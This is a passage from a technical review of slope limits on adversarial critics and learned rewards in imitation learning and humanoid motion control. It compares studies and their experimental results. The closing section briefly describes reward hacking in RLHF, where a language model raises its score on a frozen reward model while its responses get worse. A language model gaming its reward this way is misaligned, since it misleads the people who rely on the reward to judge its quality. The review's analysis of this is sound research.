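This result is surprising at first, because DRAGAN's penalty is meant to flatten the spikes on expert samples that start the cascade. Blondé and colleagues' explanation is that smoothing the reward along the lines gives the learner a path of gradually rising rewards from its own behaviour to the expert's. As its behaviour approaches the expert's, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. The other two methods use noise with a fixed spread, so late in training they mostly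 flatten the critic in places that the policy will never visit again.

The size of the noise weakens the comparison. The noise had a variance of 10 in each coordinate, while the simulator's observations are usually clipped to between −5 and 5. On Walker2d, a state and action together have 23 coordinates, so a typical displaced point lies about 15 units (√230) from its original sample. Blondé and colleagues note that with so much noise the regions around the expert's and the learner's samples almost coincide, which explains why DRAGAN and NAGARD performed alike. The experiment therefore shows that the lines work better than a diffuse cloud of points, but it gives little evidence about a penalty that actually stays close to the expert samples.

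The one-sided penalty, which only penalises slopes above 1, did about as well as the two-sided one, as it had for images. A target slope of zero worked badly unless the penalty's weight was very small. Flattening D between the learner and the expert removes the differences in reward that the learner needs. This result suggests that zero-centred penalties on D can be harmful, but it does not directly test R1, which acts on the logit and only at the expert's samples.

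### Whether satisfying the constraint predicts performance

A penalty encourages a slope limit without guaranteeing it, so Blondé and colleagues measured how well the critic kept to the limit at the states and actions that the policy actually visited. Their score for each visit is

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)²).

The score is 1 for any slope up to 1, about 0.37 for a slope of 2 and 0.02 for a slope of 3. It stayed close to 1 with the penalty along the lines, settled between 0.1 and 0.7 with DRAGAN and NAGARD, depending on the environment, and was near 0 with no penalty.

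A second experiment varied the weight of the penalty along the lines from 0.001 to 10, in powers of ten. The score rose with the weight in every environment. At a weight of 0.001, the score was usually near 0. At 1 it reached or nearly reached 1, and at 10 the policy's actions almost always met the limit. Across both experiments, settings with low, middling and high scores had correspondingly low, middling and high returns. Blondé and colleagues conclude that score and return predict each other well.

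The pattern makes the constraint a useful diagnostic, because one can monitor the critic's slope during training without knowing the true return. It is weaker evidence that smoothness caused the higher returns, because a policy that imitates well leaves the critic little to distinguish, which may flatten D by itself. D can also look flat at the samples when the logit is steep, as it did in the one-dimensional example. D evidently did not look flat in the runs without a penalty, where a score near 0 means that its slope was well above 1.

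The score also applies to D, whereas the value function learns from −log(1 − D), which is steeper than D by a factor of 1/(1 − D). That factor is close to 1 for a poor early policy and rises only to 2 when the imitation is perfect. Some methods instead use the reward log D, which is steeper than D by a factor of 1/D. When the policy is still poor and has the most to learn, D can be as low as 0.01, which makes log D 100 times as steep as D.

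Blondé and colleagues say this is why adding log D to the reward, which makes the total reward equal to the critic's logit, gave much worse results. But log D is also always negative, which can encourage a robot to fall early and end the episode. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, the one task where the robot cannot end an episode early, so the sign of the reward probably accounts for part of the difference.

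### Policies that tolerate noisy observations

A smoother critic may also make the trained policy less sensitive to errors in its observations. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tested this with an on-policy learner in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*. For each state in a batch, their algorithm takes ten gradient steps to search for the small displacement that changes the critic's probability most, then adds the size of that change to the critic's loss. This penalizes a steep drop near a sample even when the slope at the sample is zero, which R1 would miss.

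They expected a smooth critic to give a smooth value function, and a smooth value function to give a smooth policy. For the first link they prove a bound of the form

√N × d × (1 + gc + (gc)² + …),

where N is the number of coordinates in the state and c limits how much one step can amplify a change. This proof adds up lengths rather than squares, so it avoids the error of Blondé and colleagues. However, it needs a condition that many moving bodies violate. Changing one coordinate now must affect a later reward at most c times as much as changing the same coordinate one step later. Suppose the reward depends only on position. A change in velocity now alters the position at the next step, and with it the reward there. A change in velocity at that next step comes too late to affect the reward, so no value of c is large enough.

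The second link has limits too. When a policy picks the best of a finite set of actions, Rachelson and Lagoudakis prove that its choice stays the best within a distance of

(lead over the second-best action) / (2 × slope of Q).

With a lead of 1 and a slope of 100, that distance is 0.005. It shrinks to zero as the lead does, so near a tie a tiny error in the observation can switch the action, however smooth Q is. Relying on the mistaken bound would be risky here. With d = 1 and g = 0.99, it could give a slope of 7.1 and a safe distance of 0.07, which is about 14 times too large.

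Memarian and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than the theory. They trained policies on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the observations at test time. Policies trained with the smoothed critic kept much more of their performance than those trained with ordinary adversarial imitation. They also did better than policies whose critic had received noisy observations during training, even at the most favourable noise level.

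Memarian and colleagues also measured how much each policy's action distribution changed when they shifted its observations by a fixed distance. Policies that changed less at a given distance performed better under noise of about that size. These measurements support their explanation more directly than the returns do, because the penalty acted only on the critic, yet the policies were still smoother.

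Penalising the policy's own sensitivity, rather than the critic's, gave similar gains. Smoothing the critic helped less consistently in repeat tests that measured distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, with no improvement in one of the three environments.

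## Two imitation-learning studies that disagree on whether the constraint is necessary

If a peak in the reward can spread through the value function to the policy, an off-policy learner should fail unless something limits the critic's slope. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports this failure and concludes that the limit is necessary. A year later, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and, on four of the same simulated robots, got excellent results without an explicit limit.

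### Taking the penalty away

Blondé and colleagues used six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The easiest is balancing a double pendulum, which has 11 numbers in its state. The hardest is controlling a humanoid, with 376 numbers in the state and 17 in the action. Every method received the same demonstrations, which came from policies trained on the true reward, and the other settings mostly stayed the same across experiments.

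Each experiment had five runs. Blondé and colleagues count 80 random seeds, because each run used 16 parallel workers with different seeds. But the workers in a run averaged their gradients and shared the same weights, so each experiment had only five independent samples. Runs stopped after 12 or 48 hours, however many steps they had completed. This slightly disadvantages the gradient penalty, because it slows each critic update.

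Without the gradient penalty, the off-policy agents earned almost nothing. Spectral normalisation improved their returns slightly. Adding label smoothing improved them considerably, but they stayed far below the expert's. With the penalty, the agents came close to the expert, and adding label smoothing barely helped. The gap was large on every task except the double pendulum. Blondé and colleagues conclude that the penalty is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance, though they restrict the claim to their computational setting.

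They also tried two other ways to stop the critic from overfitting. The first, positive-unlabelled learning, treats the policy's samples as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad behaviour instead of labelling them all as bad. It failed to produce an expert-like policy on any task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return levelled off at about 1,000, compared with about 4,100 for the expert.

The second, random expert distillation, learns a reward from the expert's data before the policy starts training and then keeps it fixed. Its performance levelled off in the same way on every task. Once the policy was fairly similar to the expert, all its rewards were nearly equal, so it kept repeating mediocre actions and avoided falling over until time ran out. The fixed reward could not overfit further during training, but it also could not adapt to a policy that had found an easy way to collect it.

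In the on-policy experiments, by contrast, agents trained with Ho and Ermon's method reached their best performance even without a gradient penalty. They reached it sooner without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, and sooner with it on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid. Blondé and colleagues take this as support for their account of how peaks spread, because the on-policy method does not bootstrap its value estimates. Update frequency may also explain the difference. Their off-policy system updates the critic about once per worker step, while on-policy systems typically collect many steps before each round of updates, so an on-policy critic may have less opportunity to memorise the expert's data.

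### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote a single program that covers most published versions of adversarial imitation, with more than 50 design choices as adjustable settings. They drew the value of each setting independently at random. They first tried 12,083 combinations on each of ten tasks, then removed the clearly bad options and tried another 25,334 on each task. This second, main sweep used only off-policy learners, so it provides no evidence about on-policy ones.

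Five of the tasks use walking or running robots from MuJoCo. The others use a simulated five-fingered hand, which turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appear twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with demonstrations from a human operator. Besides the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, the study tested five other regularisers:

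- dropout, which sets random inputs or hidden units to zero during training;
- weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update;
- mixup, which trains the critic on blends of expert and policy samples with correspondingly blended labels;
- an entropy bonus, which rewards the critic for uncertain outputs;
- positive-unlabelled learning, as in the work of Blondé and colleagues.

Each agent's score was its average return over all of training, so fast learners scored higher. Orsini and colleagues compared regularisers by the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the best result to expect from 13 random combinations of settings. Spectral normalisation came first, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay about equal and only slightly behind. The ranking stayed the same when each regulariser had its own best settings, so spectral normalisation did not win merely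 because it has less to tune.

In a further test, they fixed the other settings at their best values, chose the critic's learning rate and observation scaling separately for each regulariser and task, and ran each combination 30 times. Regularisation made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and agents trained without it did extremely well. These are four of the five tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had found a large gap.

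| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6, all balance or locomotion | 5 locomotion, 5 with a robot hand |
| Demonstrations | up to 10 | 11 |
| Settings | one main configuration | thousands of random combinations |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.0003 |
| Critic's hidden layers | two of 100 units | one to three of 16 to 512 units |
| Gradient penalty acts on | the probability D | the logit |
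| Without a regulariser | almost no return | excellent on the four easiest tasks |
| Spectral normalisation | slight help | best overall |

Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where good scores were also harder to reach in general. In the main sweep, the best tenth of combinations finished with at least 90 per cent of the expert's score on Ant, 51 per cent on Humanoid and 25 per cent on the door task with human demonstrations.

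Regularisation helped most with human demonstrations, where smaller critics and lower learning rates also helped. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the critic overfits more easily to human habits, such as pausing to think before acting. The human operator could also end a demonstration at any time, while the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. A sharp critic can use such differences to reject the policy however well it opens the door. On both human tasks, positive-unlabelled learning beat spectral normalisation. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but they show that results from demonstrations by trained policies, the only kind Blondé and colleagues used, may not carry over to human ones.

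### A slow critic as a substitute

The critic's learning rate probably explains most of the disagreement about training without a regulariser. Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularised critic worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, about 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy and value function. Even lower rates did not help. Blondé and colleagues used 0.0005 for the critic, which is 500 times that value, higher than anything in the main sweep, and twice the rate they used for their policy.

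Both studies used the Adam optimiser, which usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. At a rate of 0.0005, a weight can move by 0.1 in 200 updates. At 0.000001, the same change takes 100,000 updates, during which the policy and its data change too, so the critic has little time to build a spike around one expert sample. Arjovsky and Bottou had seen the same problem in image generation, where longer training made a critic more accurate but a worse guide for the generator.

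The results for the different regularisers fit this explanation. Training without a regulariser worked much better with a low learning rate, as did the entropy bonus and positive-unlabelled learning, which change only the critic's loss. The other regularisers were not very sensitive to the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate acts as a regulariser when nothing else restrains the network. The learning rate may also explain why positive-unlabelled learning failed for Blondé and colleagues, who used it with their usual high rate.

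Training the critic slowly does not always help, though. When Orsini and colleagues updated the critic twice as often as the policy, results on the hand tasks improved slightly. The critic evidently needs to keep up with the policy without memorising the data, and the right speed depends on the task and the other constraints.

Spikes on the expert's data may still do harm, even though unregularised critics have succeeded. Orsini and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this when they added expert transitions to the data for training the policy and value function. On Humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the agent's own made performance significantly worse. They suspect that the critic had overfitted and rewarded the expert transitions too highly.

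The study refutes the claim that an off-policy learner always needs an explicit slope limit. An experiment with one group of settings can show that a system fails without the penalty, but it cannot rule out that some other change would fix the problem. A low learning rate may work by keeping the critic's slope moderate, but Orsini and colleagues did not report the slopes of their critics.

### Dropout and weight decay as hidden slope limits

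In a later version of their work, Blondé and colleagues replied that the two studies are complementary. They point out that the best methods in the larger study, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty, limit the slope explicitly, and argue that dropout and weight decay do so implicitly. They do not address the critics that succeeded with a low learning rate and no regulariser.

The argument is convincing for weight decay at the strength that worked best. Orsini and colleagues used a version of Adam that changes each weight w by

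−(learning rate) × (Adam's step + λw),

where Adam's step is usually no larger than 1 in size. A weight therefore stops growing once λw reaches about 1. The best value of λ was 10, far higher than in ordinary supervised learning, and it keeps every weight within about 0.1 of zero. This is close to weight clipping with a clip value of 0.1.

Hopper has 11 state and 3 action coordinates. For a critic with 14 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and no weight above 0.1, the largest possible slope of the logit is

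(√(64 × 14) × 0.1) × (√64 × 0.1) ≈ 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4.

So weight decay this strong limits the slope, and in a network this small the limit is fairly tight. With a more common λ of 0.01, the weights could grow to 100 and the limit would be too loose to matter.

The case for dropout is weaker. Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. However, most current implementations scale up the remaining units by 1/(1 − r), which cancels this factor, and the weights can also grow to compensate. Dropout probably helps by preventing the critic from relying on a tiny difference in one joint angle, since the best settings removed half of its inputs and three quarters of its hidden units at each update. This discourages some sharp boundaries but does not guarantee a bound on the slope.

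Mixup is harder to explain if smoothness is what matters. With its best setting, it trains the critic at uniformly random points on the lines between expert and policy samples, the same points WGAN-GP uses. A blend that is 70 per cent expert counts as expert with probability 0.7, so mixup encourages the critic to change evenly along the line. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless did not rank it with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay.

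### Opposite verdicts on spectral normalisation

The learning rate does not easily explain why spectral normalisation did so badly in one study and so well in the other. Orsini and colleagues found it fairly insensitive to the learning rate, and Blondé and colleagues used a rate less than twice the highest one in the main sweep.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists spectral normalisation as the critic's default setting, which would mean that the runs with a gradient penalty used both methods. The measured slopes show that in at least some of those runs, spectral normalisation was either off or not working. In a critic made of ordinary dense layers, working spectral normalisation keeps the logit's slope from rising much above 1. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the logit's, so it could never be much above 0.25. With a weak gradient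 penalty, the measured slope of D was often well above 1.

In the runs that used spectral normalisation alone, the reward was therefore flatter than the gradient penalty requires. For a poor policy with D = 0.1, the two methods allow the reward the following slopes:

- spectral normalisation: D × (slope of the logit) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- gradient penalty with a limit of 1 on the slope of D: (slope of D)/(1 − D) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1

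The looser method succeeded where the stricter one failed, so a Lipschitz reward is not sufficient for good performance, despite the work's title. The stricter method probably made the critic too flat to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

Orsini and colleagues also limited every weight matrix to a norm of 1, so flatness alone cannot explain the opposite results. Input scale may partly explain them. Blondé and colleagues gave the critic raw observations, because normalising them mostly hurt performance with the gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues tested both raw observations and observations rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the policy's angle is off by that amount, a logit with a slope of 1 can change by only 0.1 on raw inputs, which moves D from 0.5 to about 0.52. After rescaling, the same error has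 size 1 and can move D to 0.73.

Rescaling makes the critic more sensitive to coordinates that vary little and less sensitive to those that vary a lot. Orsini and colleagues found that it could greatly improve performance in some environments and greatly reduce it in others, and that in some environments its effect depended strongly on the regulariser.

The reward formula may also matter. For demonstrations by trained policies, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the logit as the reward. Its slope does not shrink when D is small, so a poor policy gets a stronger signal from the same critic. Neither study separates these explanations. Rerunning the experiment of Blondé and colleagues with rescaled inputs, or multiplying the spectrally normalised logit by a constant, would test them directly.

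The two studies also disagree about gradient penalties with a target slope of zero. Blondé and colleagues found that these worked only at very small weights. Orsini and colleagues found that a target of 1 was slightly better in most environments, but that zero was significantly better for hammering with human demonstrations. Their best overall settings include a target of zero with a weight of 1.

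The choice between penalising D and penalising the logit makes this harder to explain. If D rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, it changes by 0.8, while the logit changes by about 4.4. With the same weight, a zero-centred penalty on the logit is therefore about 30 times as large, yet the penalty on D was the harmful one. Input scaling could be responsible here too, because doubling all distances cuts either penalty to a quarter.

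### Controlling the critic's output instead of its slope

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) look for the source of instability in the training dynamics, as Mescheder and colleagues had done for image generators. They treat the critic and policy as a dynamical system and prove that it cannot settle where the policy matches the expert and D is one half everywhere if the policy also receives an entropy bonus, an extra reward for random actions that encourages exploration. When D is one half everywhere, every action earns the same reward from the critic, so only the bonus changes the policy, making it more random than the expert.

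The size of this effect depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. Suppose a task lasts one step, the expert goes left 90 per cent of the time and the critic is always optimal. At equilibrium, the policy goes left about 86 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.1, and 89.96 per cent with a weight of 0.001. A small bonus therefore causes a very small, fixed error, and it is unclear whether this explains the large swings in return that practitioners see.

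Luo and colleagues stabilise training with a controller, which in control theory is an added input that steers a system to a chosen state. For the critic, the controller adds −k(D − ½) to the rate at which D changes, which amounts to adding (k/2)(D − ½)² to the critic's loss.

Training then provably converges from nearby starting points, but only in a simplified model with one-step episodes. The model lets the probability of each action change independently, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. The proof also needs a second controller, on the policy, whose formula contains the expert's exact action probabilities, which a learner that has only recorded demonstrations does not know.

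The practical version adds a regularisation term to the training objective. Luo and colleagues tested it on five MuJoCo tasks with four demonstrations and five seeds, using Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an off-policy method similar to SAM. Returns rose faster and oscillated less, and the policies matched the expert's behaviour more closely. Discriminator-Actor-Critic originally included a gradient penalty, so the controller may supplement that penalty rather than replace it.

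Pulling D towards one half does not limit how abruptly it changes between neighbouring inputs, and a weak pull may not even stop the critic from becoming certain. For a sample that only the policy produces, the critic's loss is

−log D + (k/2)(D − ½)²,

where a high D means "policy". This loss is lowest at D = 1 for any k up to 2, so the critic still saturates. With k = 10 it is lowest at about 0.65, and by symmetry the best value for a sample that only the expert produces is about 0.35. The critic could still jump from one value to the other over a tiny distance. In this respect, the controller resembles the entropy bonus that Orsini and colleagues tested, which also acts only on the critic's output and worked well only when the critic learned very slowly.

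## Gradient penalties in humanoid motion control

Researchers who train humanoids to move like people mostly use on-policy learning. Blondé and colleagues found that on-policy imitation could succeed without a gradient penalty, but humanoid systems usually include one. Many follow the design of *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), in which the penalty was the most important component.

### Adversarial motion priors

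An adversarial motion prior is a critic that scores how closely a short piece of movement resembles a collection of recordings. Peng and colleagues use it to reward a simulated character's style of movement, while a simple hand-written reward covers the task, such as reaching a target. The earlier bottlenecked critic required the character's progress through a single recording as an input. The motion prior doesn't, so a policy can learn from many recordings at once, up to 56 clips from eight people.

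The critic sees two consecutive moments, a thirtieth of a second apart. Its input includes joint rotations and velocities, the velocity of the pelvis, and the positions of the hands and feet. It sees no actions, because motion capture doesn't record them, and nothing about the task. Its output is an unsquashed score d, and its weights move so as to decrease

The critic d is trained to minimize the following loss, whose last term is a gradient penalty with weight w: (average of (d − 1)² over recorded movements) + (average of (d + 1)² over the policy's movements) + (w/2) × (average of ‖∇d‖² over recorded movements).

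The first two terms push the critic's score towards 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the policy's movements. The third is the R1 penalty, with a weight w of 10. The policy learns on-policy, but the critic also trains on stored movements from earlier policies so that it doesn't overfit to the latest batch.

This penalty is strong compared with the rest of the loss. A critic that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2 and no penalty. The best critic's total loss can't be higher than that, so its penalty is at most 2 and the average of ‖∇d‖² over the recordings is at most 0.4. The root-mean-square slope on the recordings is then at most about 0.63 per unit of the features. As with any R1 penalty, this limit applies only on the recordings.

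### A reward with a ceiling

The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²).

| Score d | Style reward | Slope of the reward with respect to d |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For scores d between −1 and 3, the reward's slope is (1 − d)/2, which never exceeds 1 in size. Outside that range, the reward is constant at 0. The reward therefore can't change faster than the score, and any limit on the score's slope also holds for the reward. The reward peaks at 1 when d = 1 and is lower for higher scores, so a false peak in the score can't raise it above 1. The reward −log(1 − D) also can't change faster than the logit of D, but it has no upper limit.

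A false peak in the score can still earn a higher reward than perfect imitation. Without a penalty, the optimal score is (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of the recordings and the policy's movements. If the policy matches the recordings exactly, the score is 0 for every movement in them and the reward is 0.75, so an unvisited region with a score of 1 would give a reward a third higher.

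Under the formula, the reward also depends on how common a movement is. If running makes up 1 per cent of the recordings and half of the policy's movements, running gets a score of about −0.96 and a reward of about 0.04, even if the policy runs perfectly. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of imbalance on a task where a humanoid has to reach a target. When they repeated each walking clip 20 times in the reference data, the return fell from 408 to 361. Their critic uses a logistic loss, but its best output depends on p and q in a similar way.

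Peng and colleagues add half the style reward to half the task reward, so the policy can gain at most 0.5 per step by fooling the critic. The critic can still limit how well the policy performs its task. When characters had to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, those trained with recordings of walking, jogging and running earned 90 per cent of the maximum task return. Characters trained only with recordings of walking kept walking even when the target speed was high, and earned 46 per cent.

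The ceiling doesn't help a policy whose movements all score below −1, because they all receive zero reward whether they are getting better or worse. The critic's score therefore has to change gradually enough for the reward to differ between movements.

### What happened without the penalty

Peng and colleagues tested the penalty by having characters imitate single recordings, with no task reward. Without the penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. With it, training was more stable and the characters learned many skills much faster. The evidence consists of learning curves and videos that compare only the chosen penalty with no penalty, so it doesn't show whether another weight, or spectral normalisation, would have worked as well. Peng and colleagues also didn't test the least-squares loss and the bounded reward separately.

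The on-policy agents of Blondé and colleagues worked without a gradient penalty, perhaps because their demonstrations came from policies controlling the same simulated robot, so a learner could in principle match them exactly. Motion capture records human bodies, and a simulated character may be physically unable to reproduce their motion. If so, the critic can always distinguish the two, and without a penalty it can become very steep where they differ.

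Even with the gradient penalty, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground when Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the critic's input. In principle, the critic could have computed the velocities from two consecutive poses. But a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radians between them, and a critic with a limited slope can respond only weakly to such a small change. When velocity is a separate input, its value differs by 3 from that of a still joint, so the same slope allows a response 30 times as large.

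Even with all the inputs, a character learning a front flip tended to shuffle forwards. Falling ended the episode, while shuffling could keep earning a little reward. A hand-designed reward for tracking the recording gave lower pose errors on 18 of the 20 movements tested, but it had to be given the matching moment of the recording.

### An ensemble of critics

Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, developed a similar system at about the same time, but used WGAN-GP's one-centred penalty on random blends of recorded and simulated movement, also with a weight of 10. They trained 32 critics with the hinge loss and clipped each critic's score to between −1 and 1, so that, as in *AMP*, scores above 1 add no reward. The reward is the average of the clipped scores.

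Averaging the 32 critics' scores limits the harm from one critic's mistake. If one critic wrongly scores a movement 1 instead of −1, the reward rises by 2/32, or about 0.06. However, the critics share every layer except the last, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Xu and Karamouzas removed the penalty on two difficult jumps. The critics could then easily distinguish the character's movements from the reference motion, so the reward stayed very low and the policy learned almost nothing. Training also failed when they kept the penalty but used only one critic or eight, so the penalty wasn't enough by itself. With 64 critics, the ensemble became so hard to train that it missed small errors.

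*AMP* worked with a single critic, but this doesn't show that a target slope of 0 is better than 1, because the amount of training, the losses and the inputs also differed. Peng and colleagues used 100 to 300 million steps of experience per policy, while Xu and Karamouzas used only 20 million. Adding velocities to the input helped in *AMP* but made training harder for Xu and Karamouzas, whose critics already saw five consecutive poses and could use the velocities to reject movements that looked right.

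*HumanMimic* (2024) uses a Wasserstein critic for humanoid locomotion. The overall level of this critic's score can drift freely because the Wasserstein loss has no fixed targets or margins, unlike the least-squares and hinge losses.

### Penalties in robot papers from 2026

Recent humanoid papers have kept the penalty but have mostly studied other parts of the system.

| Work | Target slope | Where the penalty applies | Weight | Tested against no penalty |
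|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 0 | recordings | 10, halved in the loss | yes |
| Xu and Karamouzas | 1 | blends of recorded and simulated movement | 10 | yes |
| *ADP* (2026) | 0 | reference movements | not given | no |
| *DAMP* (2026) | 0 | blends of reference and policy movement | – | no |

*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to recover from pushes. Its critic receives momentum, contact forces and foot contacts over eight time steps instead of joint poses. In simulation, the robot stayed upright after 91.4 per cent of strong pushes, compared with 73.4 per cent for a pose-based motion prior trained on the same reference trajectories. When the critic was replaced by a reward based on the same features' distance from typical reference values, the rate was 14.1 per cent.

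The results depended heavily on the critic's inputs. The success rate fell to 28.1, 49.2 and 33.6 per cent with windows of one, four and sixteen time steps respectively, and to 30.5 per cent without the signal for whether each foot was touching the ground. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, so it is unclear whether longer windows would have worked with a different weight.

Shen, Cui and colleagues (*DAMP*, 2026) trained a Noetix N2 robot to cross stairs and rough ground without cameras. Their critic has targets of 0.5 and −0.5. They also penalise the policy's sensitivity to its observations, which limits abrupt changes in its actions. They tested removing the whole motion prior, but not the gradient penalty alone. The printed reward is max(0, 1 − d/4), which would give higher rewards to movements that the critic scores lower. This is presumably a misprint of the *AMP* formula with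 the square left out.

Two other papers give less detail about the penalty. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial motion prior with a least-squares loss and a gradient penalty as a baseline, but doesn't specify the penalty's form or weight. Mo and colleagues build their main method on an adversarial motion prior, but call gradient penalties an optional way to stabilise training and leave them out of their formulas. Four papers are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers have mostly kept the penalty from 2021 without testing it again on robots.

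### A frozen model of movement as the reward

A critic has to train alongside each new policy, which makes the reward a moving target and requires the recordings throughout training. In 2025, Mu and colleagues proposed score-matching motion priors (SMP), which replace the critic with a diffusion model. They train the model on recordings to predict the noise added to them, then freeze it. To score a policy's recent movement, the method

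1. adds known noise to the movement at three different strengths;
2. asks the frozen model to predict the noise each time;
3. divides each squared prediction error by its running average, and computes the reward as exp(−c × average error), where c is a constant.

Movements similar to the recordings give small errors. Suppose every recording is at 0 on a line and the method mixes signal and noise equally. A perfect model's squared error for a movement at x is then x², so before the rescaling the reward is e^(−cx²), a smooth bell curve that peaks at the data. This curve can't become steeper during training, but it is nearly flat far from the data.

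Even a perfect model can create a false peak. Suppose half the recordings are at −1 and half at 1, and noise makes up 90 per cent of the variance. A noisy sample then gives little indication of which side it came from, so the model's best estimate of the original is close to 0. The average squared distance between that estimate and the movement is about 0.90 for a real movement at 1, but only 0.09 for an unreal one at 0. With less noise, the two sides are easier to distinguish and the unreal movement scores worse, so the false peak depends on the choice of noise levels.

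Cheng and colleagues use a flow-matching model, which learns to turn noise into movement along a continuous path. Their method mixes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement with noise, then uses the frozen model to remove the noise in four steps. This produces a specific reference movement, a more natural version of the original, and the reward falls as the robot's actual movement departs from it. Designers can inspect this reference or apply the reward to only part of the body. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded only the lower body, the legs stayed close to the recordings but the arms and torso moved very differently.

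### Frozen models against critics

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated G1 that learned from a recording of running. One task was to reach a goal, and the other was to follow steering commands. All the policies completed their tasks about equally well. The table gives the Fréchet distance between each policy's poses and those in held-out recordings, where lower is better. They calculate it like FID, but directly on pose features, and divide it by the distance between two sets of real poses.

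| Style reward | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 ± 39 | 193 ± 14 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 1.91 ± 0.69 | 2.24 ± 0.12 |
| Frozen critic from the other task | 316 ± 207 | 253 ± 115 |
| Frozen score-matching model | 5.84 ± 0.83 | 4.11 ± 0.19 |
| Frozen flow-matching model | 5.42 ± 0.50 | 4.04 ± 0.16 |

Movement was most natural when the critic kept training. The same kind of critic, when frozen and reused, was no better than having no style reward at all. It had learned to separate the recordings from one policy's movements, and the new policy started with movements that may not have been in the critic's training data. Cheng and colleagues don't report the frozen critic's scores, so the new policies may have learned movements that the critic wrongly scored highly, or the reward may have varied too little to guide them.

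A frozen critic can still be useful when no policy is trained to raise its score. Xu and Karamouzas used their trained critics to decide when a character could safely switch from one policy to another. In 10,000 attempted switches from jumping to running, requiring an average score of at least 0.1 from the running critics gave a success rate above 95 per cent. Although the running critics had not trained on the jumping movements, the jumping policy had not learned to exploit them.

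Frozen generative models did better than a critic on tasks that needed precise timing. In Cheng and colleagues' tennis task, each style reward received information about where and when the robot should hit the ball. The robot hit 59 per cent of balls with the critic, 80 per cent with the score-matching model and 81 per cent with the flow-matching model. With the critic, though, its movements were closest to the recordings, at a distance of 5.6 compared with 17.9 for score matching and 14.5 for flow matching.

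Mo and colleagues also found higher task returns with SMP than with a critic on four of five simulated tasks, including 496 versus 299 on steering. But their critic's reward was −log(1 − D), which has no upper bound and may have competed more strongly with the task reward than the original *AMP* reward would. They didn't measure movement quality directly.

### Peaks that training does not correct

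An adversarial critic that keeps training can correct a false peak once the policy has visited it. A frozen generative model is not updated on the policy's movements, so any false peak remains for as long as the policy trains. The model was trained on noisy versions of real movements, and its predictions may be arbitrary far from them.

Cheng and colleagues guard against this in a task where the robot carries a box. They end the episode if a joint angle, the robot's height or tilt, or the box's position leaves roughly the range found in the recordings, because the model's reference there is "not meaningful". This keeps the policy out of the most extreme regions, but they check each value separately, so they can't detect an unnatural combination of individually ordinary joint angles.

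A fixed reward can also reinforce a habit that is natural but wrong for the task. The flow-matching reference starts from the robot's own movement, so a robot that plays a forehand when told to play a backhand may get a better forehand as its reference. Adding more noise makes the reference follow the command more closely. Cheng and colleagues measured the imbalance between successful forehands and backhands on a scale from 0, for equal success, to 1, for success with only one stroke. The imbalance rose from 0.24 when the mixture of movement and noise kept 20 per cent of the robot's movement to 0.73 when it kept 80 per cent, at which point most of the policies settled on the forehand.

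## Learned rewards for language models

Most learned rewards for language models stay fixed while the policy trains, like the frozen models of movement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then freeze it and train a language model to score higher on it. The score often keeps rising after the responses start to get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. A slope limit is harder to apply here than with images or robots because text does not vary continuously.

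### Slopes between discrete texts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No text lies halfway between "always" and "never", so a reward has a gradient only after the tokens are converted to vectors. The character-level generator of Gulrajani and colleagues passed vectors of character probabilities straight to the critic, and the researchers picked the most likely character at each position only when reading out a sample. The samples contained misspellings, which they attributed to the generator producing each character independently. They said it was unclear whether the approach would scale beyond a toy model.

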